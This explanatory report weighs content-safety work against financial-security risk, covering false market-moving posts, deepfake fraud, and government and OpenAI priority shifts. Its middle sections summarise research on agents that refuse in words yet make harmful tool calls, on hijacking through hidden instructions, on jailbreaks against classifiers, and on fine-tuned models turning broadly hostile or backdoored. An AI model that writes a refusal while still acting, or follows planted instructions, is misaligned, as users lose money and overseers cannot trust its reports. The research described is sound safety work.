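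The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025 began with a Fox News interview. At about 8:30 a.m., the host asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, about a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Posts on X exaggerated his answer, claiming that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The earliest post that Euronews found came from an account with about 800 followers. According to WGBH's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025), an account called Walter Bloomberg repeated the claim about a minute later to more than 850,000 followers. That account, which has no connection with Bloomberg News, had also shared the Pentagon picture as @Deltaone.

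Professional journalists then made the mistake worse. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* describes how a presenter on the business channel CNBC read the headline aloud at about 10:15 and said the channel would try to find its source. By 10:18, an employee had put the report on screen, wrongly thinking that colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters published it at 10:20, citing CNBC. Euronews found a deleted Walter Bloomberg post that cited Reuters. A trader looking for a second source would have found several, but none of them had checked the claim.

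In the clearest case from 2026, the false claim came from a government official rather than an impostor. On 10 March, during the war in the Middle East, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, posted that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. A large share of the world's oil passed through the strait before the war, and traders were expecting a long closure. Wright soon deleted the post, and the White House said no escort had taken place. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the energy department blamed an "incorrectly captioned" video clip. Several news outlets, including Bloomberg, had already repeated the claim, according to Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker*.

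The sizes in the table come from KQED for 2013, Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market* for 2023, WGBH for 2025, and both Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026) and Roytburg for 2026.

| | April 2013 | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | News agency's hijacked account | Fake picture on Twitter | Distorted interview on X | Minister's own account |
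| Part played by AI | None known | Probably made the picture | None known | None known |
| Speed | A few minutes | About 4 minutes | About 10 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| Size | S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion, about 1% | S&P 500 fell 0.3% | US shares gained $2.4 trillion | US crude oil down 14% to 19% from the previous day |
| Recovery | Within minutes | Within minutes | Gain gone by 10:41 | Partial |

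Most of these sums were not lasting losses. Markets recovered the $136.5 billion almost at once, and they gained the $2.4 trillion before losing it. The losses fell on people who traded at the wrong moment, and whoever took the other side of their trades profited. None of the four episodes was systemic in the financial sense.

The messages may not have caused all of the movement either. In the 2025 case, PolitiFact found that shares began to rise at 10:09, two minutes before the first known post on X. The rumour may have started somewhere less public, or it may have strengthened a rise already under way. Snopes says only that the Pentagon picture may have caused the 2023 dip. Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) reports that oil prices "extended declines" after Wright's post, so they were already falling.

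Prices moved least in the one episode where AI probably made the content. The apparent trustworthiness of the source and investors' eagerness for the news seem to have mattered more. In April 2025, shares had been falling for days because of the tariffs, so a hint of relief was enough to move them. Convincing pictures that are easy to make may lead to more such episodes, but text alone can still do more damage.

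### Rumours about banks

In February 2025, two British companies, the research firm Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper, published a study of how AI could help start a bank run. They used AI to produce examples of what an attacker might spread through paid advertisements. Cyprus Mail's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) describes fake news stories saying that customers' money was not safe, and memes that seemed to joke about a bank's security.

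The companies polled 500 UK residents. After seeing the false material, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to, according to Tech Monitor. The researchers projected that 1,000 such advertisements would lead at least 405 people to withdraw, which is two-thirds of those who gave either answer. With an average balance of £8,267, the total is

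405 × £8,267 ≈ £3.3 million.

The headline estimate was that £10 of advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits. This calculation requires the £10 to buy about 300 views.

Almost everything here depends on the figure of 405. Telling a pollster you would move your money takes seconds, but moving it means opening or finding another account, and the bank may deny the rumour before you finish. At the time, Britain also guaranteed deposits of up to £85,000, about ten times the average balance, so most customers would have lost nothing if their bank had failed.

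About 121,000 average customers would have to withdraw their money to take £1 billion out of a bank. At the study's rate, an attacker would need roughly 300,000 views to reach that number. If one viewer in 1,000 actually withdrew, the attacker would need 121 million views, more than twice the number of adults in Britain. The true rate is unknown, and it would probably be much higher for a bank already in trouble.

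A poll of the public also leaves out the depositors who could do the most damage. Companies often keep balances far above the guaranteed amount, as many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers did, so they have good reason to withdraw early. A rumour aimed at a few hundred finance directors, or at their AI agents, might be more dangerous than one shown to everybody. But this too is a forecast. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, notes that coverage of the study describes no bank run caused by AI.

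### A video call and a payment

Fraud provides much better evidence that false content costs money. In early 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The worker suspected a trick, but then joined a video call with deepfakes, or AI-made imitations, of the officer and several colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, the worker made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

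The thieves deceived an Arup employee who had permission to make payments, so they did not need to break into the company's computers. In that respect, this resembles the hijacking of an AI agent. The Arup fraud took more than 160 times as much money as the theft from Bankrbot's cryptocurrency wallet. So far, deceiving people has been far more profitable than deceiving agents, though many more people than agents can make large payments.

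Criminals still use the method. In August, IBTimes UK's *Wall Street's Biggest Hedge Funds Didn't Get Hacked* (2026) reported a failed attempt to use cloned voices to get into leading investment firms.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. It counted 22,364 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts losses from all complaints that year at $20.877 billion, so complaints involving AI accounted for about 4% of losses. The average loss per AI complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

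The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims often can't tell that a voice or letter came from a machine, and some never complain. But some of these frauds would have worked without AI. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, reports that criminals took $3 billion in 2025 through business email compromise, in which they pose as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. Most of these criminals probably needed only a believable email.

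### What would have stopped it

Most of these messages looked ordinary, like a hijacker's order to pay an invoice, so a filter for hateful or political content would have missed them. The false tariff headline, for example, described nearly the same policy that Trump announced two days later. Stopping such messages requires checking who sent them and whether they are true.

In 2013, the obvious remedy was account security. A second login step might have kept the hackers out even if they had stolen a password. It would not have helped in 2026, when the post came from someone authorized to use the account. Somebody in Wright's department needed to check the clip before publishing it. Journalists could limit the damage by asking people with direct knowledge, as Jennifer Griffin of Fox News did when she contacted military sources and reported that the claim was untrue.

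CNBC and Reuters could have prevented much of the 2025 episode by waiting for someone at the White House to confirm the story. Trading firms could apply a similar rule to their programs, but requiring two sources would have failed because the outlets were repeating each other. The program would have to trace the claim to someone in a position to know. That takes time, and a firm that waits will lose money to faster rivals whenever the news is true.

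Trading halts give everyone time to check whether a post is true, but American exchanges stop all share trading only after the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. That is much larger than any fall a false post has caused so far, including in the three share-market episodes, and a rise cannot trigger the halt.

Arup needed payment controls. If its rules had required the worker to ring the chief financial officer on a number already on file, it would not have mattered how convincing the thieves were on the video call. A second approver could also have helped, if that person didn't rely on the same call. The best protections against a rumour about a bank are deposit guarantees and enough cash to pay customers who leave. Participants in the Canadian workshop had similar priorities. When asked which kind of policy they preferred, 35% chose rules for AI models and agents, and 17% chose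 work on the integrity of markets and information.

False content and threats to financial security therefore overlap more in their harms than in their remedies. Even the best hate speech classifier might have prevented none of the four market episodes.

Some cases count against this conclusion, though not all are strong evidence. In November, a British court sentenced Christopher Woolcott, who had forged a £154 million takeover bid for an oil company in the hope of doubling the value of his shares. He told investigators that he had used ChatGPT for "document templates and guidance", according to Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026). A template for a takeover offer is an ordinary request, and he could have copied a real offer, though he might have given up if ChatGPT had refused. The fraud failed because the company's chief executive thought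 that a cash offer at almost twice the share price was too good to be true. The FCA, the British financial regulator, doesn't mention ChatGPT in its statement on the case, *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*.

The Pentagon picture is a better counterexample. Refusal training might not have prevented it, since someone could have asked for smoke beside an office building and added the false caption afterwards. But if the picture had carried a reliable hidden watermark, journalists and trading programs could have identified it as AI-made within seconds. The Arup fraud would have been harder with a video tool that blocked imitations of real people without their consent, although the thieves could have looked for another tool.

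In one Chinese case, content rules were the only remedy. In May, a man in Sichuan used a language model to write an article of about 3,000 characters that invented a new tax and new trading rules for the Chinese stock market. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported that the article had been taken down and that police had punished its author, who wanted to earn money by attracting readers. Xinhua gave no evidence that the article had moved prices. The authorities also accused him of making misleading predictions and distorting official policy. Such broad rules could silence an honest investor who expected shares to fall, which is the kind of expansion Andreessen predicts.

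Scam advertising is the most important exception. *Fake Trump Bitcoin Giveaway Streams Are Everywhere* (Puri, 2026) describes a deepfake livestream during the Super Bowl that promised to double any cryptocurrency viewers sent. It drew an estimated 200,000 viewers, though the number who paid is unknown. The investor Mark Cuban has accused Facebook of allowing AI-made advertisements that use his face and voice (*Mark Cuban Blasts Facebook as 'Worst of the Worst' Over AI Scams*, IBTimes UK, 2026). Victims of these scams pay willingly from their own accounts, so account security doesn't help, and a bank may see nothing wrong with the payment. The platform can prevent the loss by screening the advertisement or stopping the stream.

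Investment scams, which fall under this exception, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses the FBI counted, or about 70%. Many of these scams begin in private messages, which platforms can't easily screen, but content work could still prevent a substantial share if it targeted fraud. A developer or platform worried about financial harm may find it easier, and at present more useful, to move its classifier engineers from hate speech to scams than to payment security.

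## Whether content-safety methods also protect AI agents

Hate speech and financial attacks may need different remedies, but developers use refusal training, classifiers, red-teaming and account monitoring against many kinds of harm, including these two. Defenders of content safety can therefore argue that work on one kind of harm improves protection against the others. Whether it does depends partly on who the attacker is. Methods developed for content help much more when an agent's owner tells it to do harm, as when a fraudster has it write to victims, than when a stranger hijacks it with a hidden instruction.

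### From refusing in chat to refusing to act

Refusal training teaches a model to decline in words, which is enough in a chat because the model can only write. An agent also produces tool calls, which are structured messages that make other software take actions such as placing a trade or sending a wire transfer. A model that has learned to refuse in words may still make the harmful tool call.

*AgentHarm* (2024) tested models on harmful tasks that take an agent several steps, and many models carried out openly malicious requests without a jailbreak. In the same year, Kumar and colleagues built a web-browsing agent on GPT-4o and gave it 100 harmful tasks that people had reworded. Cartagena and Teixeira report in *Mind the GAP* (2026) that the agent pursued 98 of them, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

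Newer models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests when told to act. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested eight downloadable models on AgentHarm's requests, moving from chat to action in stages. In chat, the models refused between 72.5% and 99.8% of the requests. Instructions that encouraged them to behave as agents made little difference. Showing them the relevant tools, while still asking for an answer in words, lowered refusals in all eight. When told to use the tools, they refused between 9.6% and 79.4%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B both refused about 94% of the requests in chat, but when told to use the tools, Llama refused 10% and Gemma refused 78%.

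When models were given tools, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but the model needed a stronger signal of harm before it refused to act. So the information that refusals depend on is still present, but it has less effect on what the model does.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) included financial tools in a similar test of five downloadable models. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call. Command R 7B had the lowest rate but was not especially careful, since it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, because the agent versions of the requests named the tools to use. A safety reminder in the developer's standing instructions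 cut Gemma 3 27B's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3 14B still made unsafe calls in 39% of cases.

Commercial models had the same weakness in February, when Cartagena and Teixeira tested six of them, mostly with jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, and the other five avoided them in 21% to 33%. But Claude's lead came largely from runs in which it used no tools. In runs where a model used at least one tool, all six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Even when the standing instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, it wrote a refusal and made the forbidden call anyway in 219 runs, about one in 20. A tester who read only the written answers would have counted those runs as successes. Newer models have since replaced these six, so the rates are probably out of date, but testers still need to check what models do as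 well as what they write.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide the best evidence for defenders of content safety. They trained small models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, with no examples of tool use, and then measured how often the models fetched a web page to help with such requests. In the three cases where a model kept using the tool for harmless requests, the training reduced harmful calls but did not eliminate them. Refusal training can therefore carry over to actions. It is less clear how much it carries over to payments, because the only tool in this experiment read web pages.

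Protection also depends on which harms a model has learned to refuse. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, tested agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing in ordinary apps. Shown a task and the phone's home screen, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of tasks involving harassment and abuse but only 1.4% of those involving fraud. Seed 2.0 Pro, a model from ByteDance, refused 11.5% and 2.8%. A scam can be harder to recognise from its wording than an insult, since it may consist of sending a friendly message with a phone number in it. The fraud tasks were also among the easiest for agents to complete. But GPT-5.4 refused 51.3% of the harassment tasks and 41.7% of the fraud tasks, so a model can learn to refuse both.

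All these tests use harmful requests, but a hijacked agent starts with a harmless one and has to detect the danger while it works. *SEAM* (2026), a November test of agents that operate computers, comes closer to this situation because the harm in its tasks appears only on the screen. The open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 71% to 92% of tasks when they acted without reasoning first, and in 18% to 52% when they reasoned first. Five proprietary models carried out the harm much less often. But three of them completed only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks, so part of their safety came from failing to do tasks of either kind.

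### Classifiers, from abuse to weapons

*AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls, points out that Llama Guard, a family of content-filtering classifiers, does not assess actions themselves. Its verdict on a command that erases a computer's files depends on the surrounding words, not on the fact that the command can't be undone. The same problem would arise with an order to pay an invoice.

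The process of building classifiers is easier to reuse than a finished classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used this process to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff write rules in ordinary language that, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but block explanations of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then generates harmful and harmless examples from the rules, and software rewords and translates them to add variety. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, staff can change the rules and repeat the process.

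In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one request in 260, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduced both the refusals of ordinary requests and the computing power needed. A check based on the model's internal activity, which takes very little computing power, screens every conversation, and a more demanding check examines only those that look suspicious. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic fell to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. The system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of an experimental version, which itself needed about half as much again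 as the previous generation, so the saving over the previous generation was closer to 27-fold. In 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a single method that drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Both papers are by Anthropic staff describing their own company's product, though the testers included outsiders who could earn money by defeating it.

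One of the improvements is relevant to agents. Earlier classifiers judged the user's request and the model's answer separately, and some attacks succeeded because neither looked harmful alone. Newer ones judge the answer together with the request. A system that guards an agent needs to consider even more context, since whether "Pay this invoice" is suspicious depends on who wrote it. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes how researchers are extending content filters to do this, including one project that trained a filter on complete records of what agents did.

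Developers still need new examples. They already train specialised classifiers for prompt injection separately from filters for abusive content. Another paper titled *AgentTrust* (2026) warns that both kinds of classifier become less accurate on unfamiliar material and can miss simple disguises.

An error rate that is acceptable in chat may also be too high for an agent. Suppose a classifier wrongly stops one step in 2,000, and an agent needs 40 steps to book a trip. If the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier interrupts an honest booking is

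1 − (1 − 0.0005)⁴⁰ ≈ 2%.

### Testers and monitored accounts

Red-teaming carries over to agents better than refusal training does, because much of what testers learn is how to break systems in general. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the weapons classifiers and offered rewards of up to $15,000. One attack seemed to have defeated the classifiers completely, but the fault was in the surrounding software, which kept sending the user text for a moment after a classifier had flagged it. Someone testing a payment system would look for the same kind of fault. Gray Swan's competition on prompt injection used a similar format.

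However, agents take much more work to test. A tester can send a chatbot thousands of questions, but an agent needs apps, accounts and something to act on. Sun and colleagues ran 1,381 tasks in which a model chose only its first step. They ran 50 on real phones, where a person had to approve each action and block the final harmful one. GPT-5.4 refused 38% of the tasks at the first step but 76% of those it attempted on a phone, often because it recognised the harm partway through. A chat-style test can therefore make an agent look more dangerous than it is, not only safer.

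Account monitoring can detect fraud or hacking by a customer in much the same way as it detects an influence operation. Some misuse of agents may be hard to detect any other way. Sun and colleagues' tasks include repeatedly reporting a competitor's posts and giving large numbers of posts fake likes, where each action looks ordinary and the harm comes from repetition.

Monitoring is less useful when a stranger hijacks an honest customer's agent, because the account has no history of abuse and the theft may require only one payment. A bank that notices an unfamiliar recipient has a better chance of stopping it. Developers also can't monitor models that people run on their own machines. GUI-Owl 1.5 8B, which is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, completed 39 of the 50 harmful phone tasks and refused none.

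### Insecure code and hostile answers

Defenders of content safety can also argue that hateful answers and security failures come from the same fault in a model, so people who investigate the hateful answers may find the security problem too. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) provides the best evidence for such a link.

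The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000. Each example paired a request for programming help with code that contained a security flaw, and nothing warned the user about it. As the researchers expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. Its behavior also changed on subjects unrelated to programming, which they did not expect.

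The researchers asked the new model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model rate the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, dangerous or otherwise contrary to what the developer intended. Some praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

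The model did not become hostile in the same way when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class, or when the code was secure. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learned from the intention the examples implied, since a programmer who secretly gives people unsafe code seems to wish them harm. Other researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. It also appears in models with no safety training, so safety training cannot be the only cause.

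Researchers disagree about how the effect works. According to one account, the training strengthens a villainous character that the model learned from web text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this account with experiments on four downloadable models. The researchers found that patterns of internal activity linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger during the harmful training. Strengthening a single pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting the patterns in misaligned models made those models behave almost normally again. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns and found stories about villains and domination.

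Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how closely a question resembled the training examples in the model's internal representation before the harmful training. The less it resembled them, the less hostile the answer was afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting the same material in a different format, such as code instead of advice, roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. These results are hard to explain if the model adopts an evil character on every subject. But they do not refute Vetter and colleagues, who changed models' behaviour directly. Harmful training might strengthen the same patterns everywhere, but those patterns might affect answers mostly when questions resemble the examples.

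The experiments have clear limits. The 20% figure comes from only eight selected questions, and Betley and colleagues warn that the answers may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. Most of the training data in this research is artificial. Li and colleagues used a model to score hostility, and its scores agreed only moderately with human readers' scores.

In the main experiment, training on bad code led to hateful answers. A hateful answer can therefore be a symptom of a fault that also affects security, and a developer who sees one has reason to check the model's other work. But hateful answers can also have other causes. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to a few lines of instructions, with no sign that its training had gone wrong.

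Filtering out a model's hateful answers does not necessarily fix the fault that produced them. A filter that removed all praise of Hitler from the new model's answers would not stop it from writing insecure code. A standard refusal test might also miss the problem, because the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a message contained a particular trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss the fault.

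Better training may do more than a filter. Betley and colleagues cite work in which further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from an unrelated subject. The benefits of such training may therefore spread from one area to another, as the misalignment did. But a model that gives fewer hostile answers after this training may still write insecure code, and none of these experiments tested whether training a model to avoid hate speech makes an agent safer when it handles money.

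### How much of the work carries over

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how models from 2024 and 2025 ranked on different safety tests. After adjusting for general knowledge, it found that models that resisted jailbreaks in chat also tended to do well on AgentHarm. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between resisting jailbreaks and resisting hidden instructions was only 0.21, too weak to distinguish from chance with about 20 models.

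Of the 18 models with scores on all three main tests, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm and the second-worst on hidden instructions. GPT-4o mini's results were almost the reverse, with one of the lowest scores on AgentHarm and one of the highest on hidden instructions. A company that chose a payment agent for its record of refusing harmful tasks might have picked one of the easiest to steal from through hidden instructions. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found a similar problem across a wider range of tests, four of which ranked 12 models in orders that agreed no better than chance.

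AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, so a small model like Llama 3.1 8B may get part of its score by attempting harmful tasks and failing. The higher correlation is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.97, and some agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A correlation across models also doesn't prove that work on one problem improves the other, since a careful company may work hard on both.

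The weak link between refusing harmful requests and resisting hijacking makes sense, because a model could learn to recognise every form of racist abuse and still follow a hijacker's instruction to make an ordinary-looking payment.

No experiment has measured what share of content work also serves security, so these estimates are rough. A moderate part of general refusal training, perhaps as much as half in the best models, probably also protects against owners who give their agents harmful orders. The share is likely smaller for work confined to hate speech, because a model that refuses to write insults may still help with a scam. Very little content work helps against strangers who hijack an honest person's agent, apart from testers' skills and the software for building classifiers. Hijacking is the critics' main concern about payments, so the share there is probably well below the 0.2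 assumed for *a* in the earlier example.

Further content-safety work probably helps security less than the work developers have already done. Once a company has built a system for turning written rules into classifiers, its fraud and security teams can use it too. Collecting new slurs improves the hate speech classifier but not the shared system.

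## How governments and companies have ranked the two

Since the start of 2025, the British and American governments and OpenAI have each removed some kind of content risk from an official list of priorities. These decisions are a rough test of the critics' advice, because if further content work adds little to security, an institution that cuts it should be able to protect more systems with the same staff. However, all three kept other content work, sometimes under a new name.

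### Britain renames its institute

Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Sunak wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

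Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle argued that models had made clear progress in abilities relevant to national security over the previous 18 months, and that the public expected such a body to work on security. He added that Britain could not take advantage of AI without reducing its risks, but that is a reason for safety work of any kind, including work on bias. He did not estimate the harm from either cyberattacks or bias.

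The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced models make much worse, and problems that a government research body is best placed to solve. The last criterion limits what a company can learn from Britain's choice. The institute works closely with the intelligence services, so it may be right to concentrate on cyberattacks even if that would be the wrong choice for a developer whose own chatbot might abuse its users.

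Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned". He said it was unclear whether anyone else in government would now deal with the harms the government's AI institute was dropping, and warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. He pointed to scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. In the best-known Dutch case, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, relying partly on a risk-scoring system that took nationality into account. Many families had to repay large sums. An automated system had helped to take people's money unjustly, without any hacking or hateful text, so critics who worry about software that makes financial decisions also have reason to want somebody to study bias.

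Kyle answered that his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition the government had launched in 2023 with up to £400,000 to award. The AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, according to its *About* page.

In UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He argued that security and transparency support each other, but gave no example of a security failure that more attention to bias would have prevented. He argued more convincingly that if the government stops examining the data that developers train on, it may leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

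The government suggested that little had changed. Kyle said in *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement to Parliament, that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. His department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities". That claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description of the institute. But if it is true, few people there were working on those subjects, so dropping them could not free many for other work.

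Much of the work the AI Security Institute kept is content safety. One of the six risk areas in its research agenda, "human influence", covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people. Under that heading, the institute published research in April 2026 on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The institute was also looking for ways to combat AI-made child sexual abuse material.

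The agenda describes how the institute tests whether models will help criminals. In these tests, a security institute is using a content-safety method to reduce financial crime. It worked with other parts of government to write questions a criminal might ask, such as how to embezzle money from a company without its auditors noticing. A second model then sorted the answers into refusals, insubstantial answers and substantial ones. The institute tells developers about gaps it finds in their refusal training. The tests used only text and single questions, so they are a poor guide to what an agent would do with access to an account.

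The AI Security Institute created its Societal Resilience Team, which has a similarly mixed brief, in response to problems that include chatbots encouraging young people to harm themselves and AI agents causing instability in financial services. Britain therefore treats both propaganda and financial stability as subjects for a security institute, without ranking finance above propaganda. The subjects it dropped were bias and freedom of speech.

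### The United States changes its mind about which content matters

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said that officials had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new centre was to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models.

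In its AI Action Plan, published the following month, the White House told NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies use this framework voluntarily to decide which risks to look for. NIST's 2024 companion guide for generative AI lists 12 risks, including hateful content, "information integrity" and information security. If NIST deletes an entry, some companies may stop testing for that risk, but the deletion would not add security engineers or improve defences against prompt injection.

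The Trump administration dropped misinformation as a general category but continued to act against sexual deepfakes, Chinese propaganda and what it regarded as left-wing bias. On the day the White House released the plan, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and he named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Under the plan, CAISI was to check whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. In May, Trump had signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

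In September 2025, CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones on both content and security. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the misleading claims that the Chinese government promotes, and agents built on its most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions. DeepSeek has to obey some of the world's strictest content rules, but obeying them had not made its agents hard to hijack. The company may have had fewer people working on security, and CAISI, as an American agency, has an interest in finding fault with Chinese products.

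In January 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute, its staff devised new hijacking attacks that raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81%. A year later, the renamed centre asked companies and researchers for advice on securing AI agents. This looks like one line of work that continued through a change of government.

The centre's future depends on Congress as well as the White House. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In October, the Federal News Network opinion article *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to rebuild its expertise. If the government is losing specialists, it could cut content work and still do less security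 work than before.

### China puts political content first

China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require output to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, as well as ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks based on these rules. The first eight concern political and other banned content, and the next nine concern discrimination.

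To meet the standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable questions. The acceptable questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a developer cannot comply by making its model avoid politics altogether. Under the standard, developers should also watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of these risks.

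Chinese authorities have since paid more attention to frontier risks, which come from the most capable models. The second version of a national safety framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But the framework is guidance, while a company must meet the content rules before it can offer a service to the public. A new national standard based on the 2024 document took effect in November 2025, so the content requirements remained in place alongside the newer concerns.

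A government can apparently add catastrophic risks to its list without removing hateful or false content, as developers did when they took up cybersecurity and weapons. But the Chinese rules illustrate Andreessen's fear of censorship, because the filters that block racial hatred also block criticism of the state. They are weaker evidence for his prediction that modest speech rules will inevitably grow, since China censored political speech long before it regulated AI.

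### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI has probably come closer than any other large developer to publicly taking the critics' advice. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set out how the company would monitor its models for catastrophic abilities in four categories, including persuasion. A model would reach the top risk level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion.

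The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came out in April 2025 without persuasion. It reserves the closest tracking for abilities that create a risk meeting five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can follow the ability closely enough to show how great the danger is.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
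- **Net new:** nobody could do the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent or repair it.

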